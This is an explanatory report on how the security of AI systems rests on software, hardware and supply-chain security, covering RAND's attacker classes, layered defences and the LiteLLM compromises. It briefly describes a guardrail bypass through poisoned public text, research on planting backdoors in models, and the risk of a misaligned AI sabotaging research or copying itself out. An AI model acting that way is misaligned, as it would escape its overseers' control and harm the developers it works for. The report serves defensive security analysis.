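# How the Security of AI Systems Depends on Software and Internet Security

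## What an AI system runs on and what can go wrong

An AI system is the software, hardware and services through which people use a trained model. The model is a set of learned numbers, called model weights, stored in ordinary files. The weights do nothing on their own, but anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Most of what is needed to turn those files into a service comes from outside the company that offers it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) treats the model as one component of a larger system and groups the places where an attacker could strike into the model, its data, the software frameworks, the run-time environment and the hardware.

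### From the browser to the weights

A question typed into ChatGPT, Claude or Grok typically follows the path below. This description is approximate because AI companies publish little about their set-ups and each builds some parts itself.

The user's question starts in a browser, which Google, Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla wrote partly using other people's libraries (reusable pieces of code). An attacker who controls the browser can read the conversation before it is encrypted and act as the user for as long as the session lasts.

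The browser encrypts the question and sends it to the user's internet provider, which passes it on through networks owned by several other firms. If the encryption fails, anyone along the way may read or change the question, and if the routing fails, it never arrives. On 3 September 2026, a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for about half an hour, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

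Next, the service has to verify the user's identity. The user presents a credential, meaning a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity, and Apple or Google often checks it. In November 2026, signing up through Apple stopped working for some new users of Claude's iOS app. Anthropic told them they could still use Google or an email address, in notices reproduced in IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026). That failure was a nuisance, but a login service that lets in the wrong person is far worse, because everything behind it then treats the intruder as the account's owner.

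Behind the login is usually a gateway, such as the open-source program Envoy. The gateway's settings determine which customers get answers from which version of a model (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). A wrong setting can therefore change the answers a customer gets even if the models themselves haven't changed.

The request then reaches the serving software. Two common choices are the open-source projects Ray Serve, which spreads requests over many machines, and vLLM, which runs the model's operations on the chip. Serving software normally has both the weights and the user's question in readable form, so a flaw that lets an outsider run code there exposes both.

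These programs run in containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. Kubernetes, which Google started and a large open-source community now maintains, assigns the containers to machines. In December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring service whose settings made every machine in each cluster send Kubernetes resource-intensive requests at the same time. The requests overwhelmed the controlling part of Kubernetes in most of the large clusters, and nearly all of OpenAI's services were down for four hours. *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (Willison) quotes the company's analysis.

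The containers run on an operating system, nearly always Linux, which is built by thousands of programmers at many companies. Its core, the kernel, controls which files and parts of memory each program may read, so whoever controls the kernel controls everything that runs on it. The operating system can also fail without an attack. In June 2025 a daily automatic update restarted a network program on OpenAI's servers. The restart conflicted with a networking agent that OpenAI runs there, and the affected servers lost all their network routes. OpenAI reported that error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for its API, the interface that developers use. The Stack's *Why a "routine" Ubuntu update knocked ChatGPT offline* identifies the operating system as Ubuntu, a version of Linux from the British company Canonical.

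A driver connects the operating system to the accelerator, the chip that does the model's arithmetic. Nvidia writes the driver for its own chips. Part of it runs with kernel privileges, so a flaw there can be as serious as a flaw in Linux. Drivers can also cause problems that are harder to notice. Cesarano and Monperrus note that an update to how a driver handles floating-point numbers can change a model's outputs and the course of its training.

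Nvidia designs most accelerators and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, while Google designs its own. The company that runs a model may not own the chips. Epoch AI's data centre directory entry *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, as owner of the chips there and Anthropic among the users, so one AI developer depends on a competitor's hardware. An owner can switch the machines off and may be able to read the data passing through them unless there is special protection. Smith and Ingram cite research in which people with physical access to an accelerator recovered a complete model from unencrypted traffic inside the computer.

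Finally, the system needs the model's weights, which the serving software copies into the chip's memory from a storage system such as Amazon's S3. If the files are missing, the user gets no answer. If someone has altered them, the user may get a wrong answer that looks right. If someone has stolen a copy, the system still answers as usual, and the company may not notice the theft.

### Theft, tampering and outages

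Computer security has a classic term for what the company loses in each case, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies all three to AI.

Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and the clearest way for an AI company to lose it is to have its model weights stolen. The loss is permanent because the company cannot take back the stolen copy.

Integrity means that nobody has secretly changed the system. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. They say the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek learned from that text, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

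Availability means that the system works when people need it. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within the same few hours. Walker (2026) remarked in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, while SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no demonstrated common cause, but did not rule out a shared dependency that public status pages do not show. A business that pays a second provider as a backup cannot tell from outside whether both providers rely on the same component.

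Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives protect availability reasonably well, since outages cost revenue, but that integrity gets too little attention. Their view of the incentives seems right. The public record is also skewed toward outages, because users notice them within minutes, whereas a theft or a hidden change leaves the service running. Known incidents therefore probably give a poor picture of how often each kind of loss happens.

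### Flaws, patches and the parts that have to hold

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Smith and Ingram mention one in LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other programs, where a component meant for arithmetic could run arbitrary code. A patch is the maker's repair for a vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it. Installing a patch also carries a risk. After the June 2025 outage, OpenAI switched off automatic daily updates on its accelerator machines and moved to a controlled schedule. This makes another such outage less likely but can leave a known flaw open for longer.

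A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker and the wider security community do not yet know about or have not yet dealt with, so there may be no patch to install. RAND, an American research organisation, distinguishes five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and the ease of obtaining a zero-day varies enormously between them.

The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to get in. Every step from the browser to the storage system adds to it, and so do employees' laptops. The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes firmware, the code built into devices. People often confuse the two ideas. A public help page is part of the attack surface, but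 the safety of the weights need not depend on it. Their safety may depend entirely on an accelerator's firmware, even though most outsiders would find that firmware hard to reach.

### The argument for dependence

A program cannot be more secure than the parts it must trust. *The Inevitability of Failure* (Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues, 1998), a paper from the US National Security Agency, argued this and criticized the industry for adding security to applications while neglecting the operating systems underneath. It used an older phrase, "fortress built upon sand", to describe the result.

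The reasoning of Loscocco and colleagues is easiest to follow with a program that guards a file, where one piece decides whether to allow a request and another enforces the decision. An intruder can get in by altering either piece, feeding false information to the deciding piece, impersonating it, or reaching the file by another route. The program cannot rule these out on its own, because it depends on the operating system to keep other programs away from its files and memory. Encryption does not remove this dependence. Loscocco and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, a flawless hardware device that holds the keys and does the encrypting. Without help from the operating system, nothing guarantees that an application calls the device at all, or that it is connected to the real one.

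An intruder who controls the kernel of a server hosting a model can read the model's weights from memory without making a request, even if the serving software checks every request perfectly.

An AI system's security also depends on the tools used to build its software. One such tool is the compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, describes a compiler doctored to add a secret password to the login program and to add the same doctoring to every new version of the compiler. The source code of both programs could then be clean, and an inspector who read every line would find nothing. Thompson concluded that reading source code gives no protection against untrustworthy tools, and that flaws are harder to find at lower levels of the system.

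The risk grows with the number of parts a system depends on. Suppose a security claim depends on 100 parts, and each has a 99% chance of going a year without an attacker finding and exploiting a flaw in it. If the parts are independent, the chance that all of them get through the year is 0.99^100, or about 37%. These figures are only an illustration, and real flaws are not independent. But real systems have many more than 100 parts. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 packages underlying a typical set of 48 open-source projects.

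### Where the argument stops

It would be a mistake to read that count as 11,508 ways to steal the weights. The argument covers only the parts that a system must trust, and few parts need trust for every purpose. In an ordinary set-up, control of a part gives an attacker roughly the following:

| Part under the attacker's control | The user's conversation | The weights | The service |
|---|---|---|---|
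| Internet provider | Unreadable while encryption holds | Out of reach | Can cut off its own customers |
| Login service | Can open accounts that rely on it | Out of reach, unless staff log in through it too | Can lock out the same accounts |
| Serving software, or the operating system beneath it | Can read and alter it | Can copy and alter them | Can stop it |
| The chips, through their owner | Readable without special protection | Readable without special protection | Can stop it |

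The special protection is confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated while in use, even from the machine's operator.

A designer can also limit what each part of a system can do. Loscocco and colleagues wanted operating systems to give each program the least privilege it needs and confine it to its own domain. A confined program may still misbehave, but the damage stays in that domain. A sandbox applies the same idea by providing an environment meant to keep a program, in this report often an AI model, from reaching anything outside it.

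Firefox shows how well this can work with outside libraries, which the browser uses for jobs such as checking spelling and reading fonts. Mozilla's engineers compile six of these libraries to WebAssembly, a format that restricts a program to its own area of memory, and then translate the result back into ordinary code. According to Mozilla's current documentation, *RLBox sandboxing*, a memory error in one of these libraries cannot corrupt the rest of the process. When the technique reached all the main versions of Firefox, Mozilla wrote in *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) that even a zero-day in an isolated library should pose no threat to the browser, "assuming we did it right". Deian Stefan, one of the researchers behind the technique, said in a UC San Diego news release that the aim was to "minimize how much code we need to trust". In the invented example, cutting the trusted parts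 from 100 to 10 raises the chance of a safe year from 37% to about 90%.

Mozilla's condition is a serious one, though. The isolation mechanism is now part of the trusted computing base, and it has to be switched on. Some builds of Firefox don't use it and link the same libraries as ordinary code. Isolation also helps some components more than others. A spelling checker can work without access to the user's passwords, but serving software needs access to the weights. The remaining option for such components is to make the code itself more reliable, for instance with memory-safe programming languages or mathematical proof.

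### Whether AI is software like any other

Because AI depends on ordinary computing, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) starts with software security. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, by Lai and Spring, states the agency's position that AI is "a type of software system" and that its makers should therefore build it to be secure by design. This means treating customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea to the product's retirement, and shipping a product that is safe to use without extra settings or cost. In its wider sense, the term also means that the design prevents whole classes of flaw and that the maker takes responsibility for any flaws that remain.

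Lai and Spring accept that some problems are specific to AI, such as images subtly altered to make a model misread them, but they hold that these matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can fool the model, but can also break into the computer it runs on, which attackers already know how to do. Smith and Ingram agree that ordinary intrusions are often more practical than mathematical attacks on models, provided the attacker can get into the system. That condition matters a lot, because someone with only a chat window has little to attack except the model.

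An engineer can check an ordinary program by reading its source code, comparing two versions line by line, or rebuilding it and confirming that the result matches bit for bit. In reply to CISA, Cesarano and Monperrus argue that none of these methods work for a model's weights. A trained model's behaviour "cannot be inferred from inspection alone", and two training runs with the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can confirm that a customer has the file the developer released, but not whether an intruder in the training cluster interfered with the model's training.

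CISA's position seems to hold almost without qualification for theft, since the weights are files and can be stolen like any others. It is weaker for tampering. In Banerjee and Aarne's account of the DeepSeek case, nobody had to break into the company's computers. The company trained on text that was publicly available, and patching every server would not have kept that text out. They also cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those models are small by current standards, so applying the result to the largest models is an extrapolation.

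Lai and Spring want developers to list a model's data, along with its code, in a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of parts. The list would help to trace a bad document afterwards, but it would not show what the model had learned from it. Cesarano and Monperrus propose using special measures only for training. Preparing the data and converting the finished files can give the same result every time, so engineers can check those steps in the usual way. Confidence in the training would then depend on signed evidence that the developer followed a known procedure under controlled conditions, and on the signer's honesty.

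## Choosing the attacker to defend against

A company that runs an AI model cannot protect every part of it against every attacker. Keeping hobbyists away from the weights mostly takes standard products and sensible settings, which cost little, but stopping a foreign intelligence service may require rebuilding data centres and changing how researchers work every day. The company has to decide which attackers it wants to stop before anyone can judge whether its system is secure, because a system that is safe from hobbyists may still be easy for an intelligence service to break into.

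General security frameworks increasingly let each organisation decide which attackers to defend against. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) accepted that this works when a breach mainly hurts the company that suffers it. But companies that choose for themselves can reach very different ideas of adequate protection, and the theft of a frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as the best of its time, could harm people who had no part in the choice. RAND therefore proposed a common scale of attackers and a matching scale of defences, which give companies and regulators shared terms even when they disagree about how much protection is needed.

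The scale covers only the theft of weights. RAND left out poisoned training data, for example, because poisoning rarely helps an attacker steal a model. A company worried about tampering has to reconsider which attacker to defend against, and that attacker may be much weaker, as the DeepSeek case suggests.

The attacker to defend against can also differ between assets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to research ideas and design know-how. In the paper's example, a company protects its weights at the fourth level and its ideas at the second because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

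### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity, which combines people, time, money and whatever the attacker already has in place. Attackers in each class can do everything that attackers in lower classes can.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 |
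| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, and also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state groups, on standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on top priorities | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

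The classes describe single operations. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so the same state may be an OC4 attacker for one company and an OC5 attacker for another, depending on how badly it wants each target. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, applied this reasoning to a possible "Manhattan Project" for AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, he said it would need the highest level of protection only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China.

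The budgets leave out what an attacker already owns. A state that has developed a way into the Chrome browser can use it many times, and each further use costs far less than the first. RAND therefore warns against concluding that a $500,000 way into Chrome is too expensive for a given operation.

RAND's OC3 class awkwardly combines insiders and criminal gangs. A disgruntled senior researcher may have no hacking skill but can already open systems that a gang would spend months trying to reach. RAND groups the two because stopping either one takes a similar investment, but acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. A company that says it can stop OC3 should therefore have to show that it can stop both. Choosing OC2 instead leaves insiders out of the plan entirely, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system protected at that level.

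### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six came from the national security side of government and six from the wider security industry, and the rest were independent AI experts or specialists in insider threats.

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, from these interviews and published material. It found evidence that most of them had already worked against a real system. It also included some that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts said they knew from cases that had never become public.

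The vectors fall into nine categories. Four are the daily business of any security team:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system altogether, for instance through a less protected copy of the weights

Another four reach beyond the company's own computers:

- supply chain attacks
- unauthorised physical access
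- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted employees

The ninth category contains the attacks specific to AI, but two of its five vectors are existing flaws in machine-learning software and deliberate tampering with that software's supply chain. The other three depend on the model itself: prompts that make the system run code, extraction of the weights through the model's answers, and distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on those answers. So for theft at least, RAND's list supports CISA's view that AI security starts with software security. Many of RAND's examples also involve ordinary security failures. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and a patch for that flaw had been available for more than two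 years.

RAND scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, a 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The scores are for one operation against an average technology company with basic, widely available protection, so attacks on a well-protected company should succeed less often. An attack counts as a success even if it only helps the attacker get closer to the weights, so a 5 doesn't mean that the attacker has an 80% chance of stealing them.

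The scores are less exact than they look. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. It then took the rough middle of their opinions and discarded claims that known cases contradicted. The scores are good enough to separate easy attacks from very hard ones, but the difference between a 2 and a 3 deserves little weight.

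RAND treats a score of 1 as infeasible and anything higher as feasible. Of the 38 vectors, 10 are feasible for amateurs, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is between OC2 and OC3, well below the level at which states are involved. A company with employees and money therefore has to deal with about three quarters of the vectors, even if it has no reason to fear foreign intelligence services.

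### What only states can do

RAND counts eight vectors that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5:

| Vector | What it involves | OC4 score | OC5 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoors | A secret way in, built into an algorithm, protocol or product that controls access | 2 | 2 |
| Model extraction | Recovering the weights from the model's answers | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels | Learning secrets from by-products such as a device's radio emissions | 2 | 3 |
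| Penetrating hardware security | Defeating the physical protection of a device | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | Taking equipment or data by force | 2 | 4 |
| Evading physical access control | Getting past locks, badge readers and guards | 3 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | Getting a trained agent hired | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | Using investments or legal pressure to make the company give access | 3 | 5 |

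A ninth vector, military takeover, also fits the description, but its only score above 1 is a 2, for OC5. "Infeasible" is a strong word for all of these, since a score of 1 can mean up to a 20% chance of success.

Most of the eight require an attacker to get near the equipment or inside the organisation, and better software would do little to stop them. A security team made up entirely of software engineers might easily overlook them, and RAND suspects that many companies have. States also have an advantage over gangs on other vectors. Direct access to a large stock of zero-days scores 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Of the 38 vectors, 20 score 5 for OC5, and criminals can also attempt most of those, though with less success.

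### Five levels of protection, and the dispute about the top two

RAND bases each security level on a class of attacker. An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, an SL2 system can probably stop most OC2 operations, and the same pattern continues through SL4. RAND claims less for SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In 2024, it judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system.

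For each level, RAND drew up a benchmark listing the measures it estimates to be the minimum. It normally adds measures against an attack vector at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector, so protection against side channels starts at SL4. The cost rises quickly from level to level. At SL3 the security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is more. At SL4 it has about 100 people, at least ten of whom need first-hand experience with capable state attackers.

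The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more protection and others slightly less. Above SL3, they disagreed about whether the extra levels make sense at all. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Both views imply that money spent on SL5 is wasted, so SL5 is worth paying for only if the truth lies between them. If the first view is right, a company can stop at SL3. If the second is right, the company cannot keep such an attacker out however much it spends, and can only decide whether to build a model that the attacker would want.

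The optimists have to explain RAND's list of victims, which includes US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. All had invested heavily in security, although possibly none would have met the SL3 benchmark. The pessimists' view is harder to test, because outsiders see few of the successful attacks and presumably even fewer of the failed ones. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

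Opinions also seem to depend on where people have worked. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts about protecting research ideas, some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money. Those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential. The intelligence people may know about attacks that the others have never seen, or may just be used to such rooms. An AI company can't easily tell which, so it has good reason to include both kinds of people on the team that makes the choice.

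Much of the remaining disagreement was about how much the measures would slow work and limit collaboration. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Choosing which attacker to defend against settles part of this argument, because a rule that is excessive against criminals may be the minimum needed against a state that plants employees.

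### Planning for the strongest attacker

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has started to plan for OC5 anyway. It brings together engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre firms. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adopts RAND's top class of attacker almost unchanged, with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion, backed by state infrastructure and access built up over decades.

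They also explain why a state might go to that expense. Their main case is an AI company that has come close to automating its own research. Much of a model's value would then come from its work inside the company, and a rival state would have a strong motive to steal it or to prevent others from having it. Internal use also makes a severe defence more practical. RAND had assumed that frontier models must be available online to customers, which limits how far anyone can isolate them, but a model that mostly does internal research can operate with far less contact with the outside world.

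The draft has a wider scope than RAND's report. It also covers the model's inputs and outputs, and research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model. It aims to protect integrity and availability as well as secrecy. It treats a misaligned or compromised AI model as a kind of insider, which might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. The first version has no measures specific to that threat, though many of the defences against states would help against it.

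Secure buildings and suitable chips take years to obtain, so a company that waits for signs of an OC5 attacker before preparing will start too late. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A company could then prepare for the strongest attacker now without yet accepting all the daily restrictions.

### Many routes, few layers

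Once a company has chosen which attacker to defend against, it has to close every route that attacker can use. RAND points out that attack vectors from different categories are often independent paths to the model's weights. Spending more on fixing software flaws therefore doesn't make up for weak physical security, such as an unlocked door.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose there are nine independent routes, one for each of RAND's categories, and the company has a 95% chance of blocking an attack on each. If the attacker tries all nine, the chance that every defence holds is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, so at least one attack succeeds about 37% of the time.

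Now the company spends its whole budget on one route and raises the probability of stopping an attack there to 99.9%. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is now 1 − (0.999 × 0.95⁸), which is still about 34%, and would be about the same even if that route were perfectly protected. Raising all nine routes from 95% to 99% would reduce it to about 9%. Real routes are not fully independent, and a real attacker might try only the weakest, in which case money spent on a route that was already strong would achieve nothing.

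The defender can have the advantage along a single route of attack, because the attacker has to get through every layer of defence. If there are four layers and each fails 20% of the time, all four fail together only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴), provided that the failures are independent. If the same flaw causes all four to fail, they fail together 20% of the time, and four layers protect no better than one.

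This is why RAND asks for *independent* layers, each of which should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated all the others. It asks for two at SL3, meant to withstand an attacker who occasionally has a zero-day; four at SL4, for an attacker who has many; and eight at SL5, for an attacker who can produce new ones at a high pace. The table applies the same invented failure rate of 20% to these numbers of layers. Its last column adds a 1% chance of a shared flaw that defeats every layer at once.

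| Level | Independent layers | All fail, no shared flaw | All fail, with a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | 4% | 5% |
| SL4 | 4 | 0.16% | 1.2% |
| SL5 | 8 | 0.0003% | 1.0% |

If there is even a small chance that the layers share a flaw, going from four layers to eight adds almost no protection. The company would do better to look for what the layers have in common, including any trusted computing base they share. If two security programs run on the same Linux kernel, an attacker who controls that kernel can defeat both. Two approval steps that accept the same administrator's login give little more protection than one, because an attacker with that login can pass both.

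RAND wants reviewers to test each layer separately and to count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system, even when the other layers have held. Without such a rule, a broken layer can go unnoticed behind the working ones, and the company will believe it has more working layers than it does.

### When AI supplies the skill

RAND's classes link an attacker's skill to people and money. This was reasonable in 2024, since someone with $1,000 and a few free days could not hire ten experienced hackers. AI is weakening that link. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial with 157 participants that ended in January 2026, most people who attempted the hacking challenges struggled even with a chatbot's help. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reports that AI agents later solved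 each of the same challenges in under an hour, and all of them for a total of less than $20, a small fraction of the $1,000 OC1 budget. No defender was watching those systems, so the result is little guide to how an attack on an alert company would go.

AI help for attackers doesn't change the definitions of the classes, which use fixed quantities such as a $1,000 budget, but it can make the scores and the benchmarks that depend on them out of date. Finding and exploiting a single zero-day scores 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3. If AI help raised an amateur's score from 1 to 2, RAND's rule would move the measures against that vector down into SL1. A company could then meet the full 2024 benchmark for SL1 and no longer be able to stop amateurs.

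RAND did expect some scores to change quickly and marked seven: those for social engineering (tricking people into giving access), password cracking, and the five AI-specific vectors. It marked none of the vectors for running unauthorised code, which are the ones the new results affect most directly.

The follow-up report keeps the 2024 attacker classes word for word, but some of its experts' ratings look different. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that even amateurs (OC1) could feasibly compromise the software supply chain, whereas in 2024 RAND had given them a 1 for tampering with outside code that a company builds into its own. This difference is weak evidence of a trend, because ideas are easier to steal than weights. The experts' workshop took place in May 2025, so their ratings also cannot reflect the newest AI agents.

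AI may increase the number of attacks as well as their quality. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, argues that many security programmes implicitly rely on a shortage of skilled attackers. (Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.) RAND's scores have the same weakness, because each describes a single operation. Suppose, as another invented example, that an attack works 10% of the time. It would count as infeasible on RAND's scale, but ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

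Sperisen and colleagues warn that testing only attacks leaves out how AI helps defenders. AI also doesn't help equally with every attack vector on RAND's list. It can't carry out an armed break-in or give a criminal the legal powers of a state. Most of the eight vectors that set states apart will probably continue to do so, while the software skills that used to separate OC3 from OC1 become easy to obtain. A company that chose OC2 in 2024 because it thought nobody more skilled would target it should reconsider that choice.

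## Checking the software that comes from others

An AI company can only check outside software that it knows it is running. AI companies don't publish lists of the packages they use, so the best public guide is an April 2026 count by Cesarano and Monperrus, two researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm.

### Counting the packages

Cesarano and Monperrus began with the jobs that an AI system requires, such as storing data, training models and serving answers. They had a large language model propose open-source projects for each job. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, showed that someone used it in production. This left 48 projects, with at least one for every job.

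The 48 projects declare 4,664 packages that they need directly. Those packages bring in 11,508 transitive dependencies, which are packages included only because another package needs them. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many.

Of the 82.6 million lines of code, 51 million belong to shared infrastructure such as container, build and monitoring software. Data preparation, training and serving all rely on this layer, so an attacker who compromises one part of it may reach all three. A security team with little time should probably check this layer first, even though the AI libraries are the more obvious place to look.

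The count leaves out dependencies that exist only while programs run, such as a container's calls to the Linux kernel or a training job's use of an accelerator driver. For parts written in C and C++, it includes only direct dependencies. It also describes a reference stack rather than any laboratory's own. A real company may use only some of the 48 projects and write much of the rest itself.

The more packages there are, the more likely it is that at least one will have a malicious release. If each of the 11,508 packages independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a malicious release (an invented rate), the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.9999^11,508, or about 68%. A malicious release harms only those who install it, so this isn't the chance of a break-in.

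The assumption that malicious releases are independent is also wrong. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the main public registry of Python packages, describes a cycle in which attackers steal credentials from developers who install one bad package, then use those credentials to compromise the next package. In October 2026 someone put a worm into tensorlake, a package on the JavaScript registry npm. The worm stole credentials and could republish itself through other packages, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). If malicious releases in the invented example always came in groups of five, the chance of a bad year would fall to about 21%, but every bad year would bring at least five malicious releases.

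### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs call more than 100 language models through one interface. A LiteLLM server often holds a company's keys to every model provider it uses, which makes it attractive to thieves. Attackers got credential-stealing code into LiteLLM's releases twice in 2026. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that LiteLLM had over 95 million downloads a month at the time of the first attack. Both attacks involved its build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes new versions.

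The March attack started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its pipeline. A group called TeamPCP had compromised Trivy a few days earlier, and LiteLLM's pipeline always fetched the newest version, as JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two further causes. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could therefore read the credentials, which the attackers used to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. These were releases of the real package, as Datadog Security Labs stress, so watching for look-alike names would not have helped developers.

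Dholakia and Jaff put the exposure at about 40 minutes, while PyPI counted 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits the other evidence better. PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 a minute, compared with a normal rate of about 1,700 LiteLLM installs per minute. PyPI also estimated that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs took whatever version was newest.

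LiteLLM then reworked its pipeline and moved its release system to a separate repository, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), an article from the Korean PyTorch community. The October attack got past these changes because a key leaked in May still worked. According to the company's account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM had accidentally published a configuration file containing a master key to one of its internal tools. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and decided to revoke the key, but nobody did. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to find a token with the powers of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, where the company keeps its code.

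On 21 October, the attacker pointed the release system at a look-alike repository, and the official pipeline built, signed and published its code. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could approve a release, and the attacker had stolen tokens from two. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the original rule with the owner's token, so relaxing it may not have mattered much.

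PyPI quarantined the release after about 1 hour and 43 minutes, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The container images stayed up for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in April that the LiteLLM attackers had obtained valid signatures from the legitimate build system. That doesn't match PyPI's and LiteLLM's accounts of the March attack, in which stolen publishing credentials were enough, but it fits what happened in October.

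State hackers, as well as criminals, attack open-source packages. Amazon attributes the recent surge in these attacks to a North Korean hacking group, according to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026). An AI company that expects state attackers should therefore include package security in its defences against them.

### Model files, open servers and copied code

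A model file ought to contain only numbers, but Python's widely used pickle format also allows instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 models containing malicious instructions of this kind on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

Developers have since added safeguards, but the problem remains. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2025 researchers were still finding models that exploited the same weakness. They also describe how Keras, a popular AI library, added a "safe mode" but lost part of the benefit by continuing to accept files from older versions, which it opens with the old, vulnerable code. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research from 2026 which found that ways to run an outsider's code are still common in the software that loads models.

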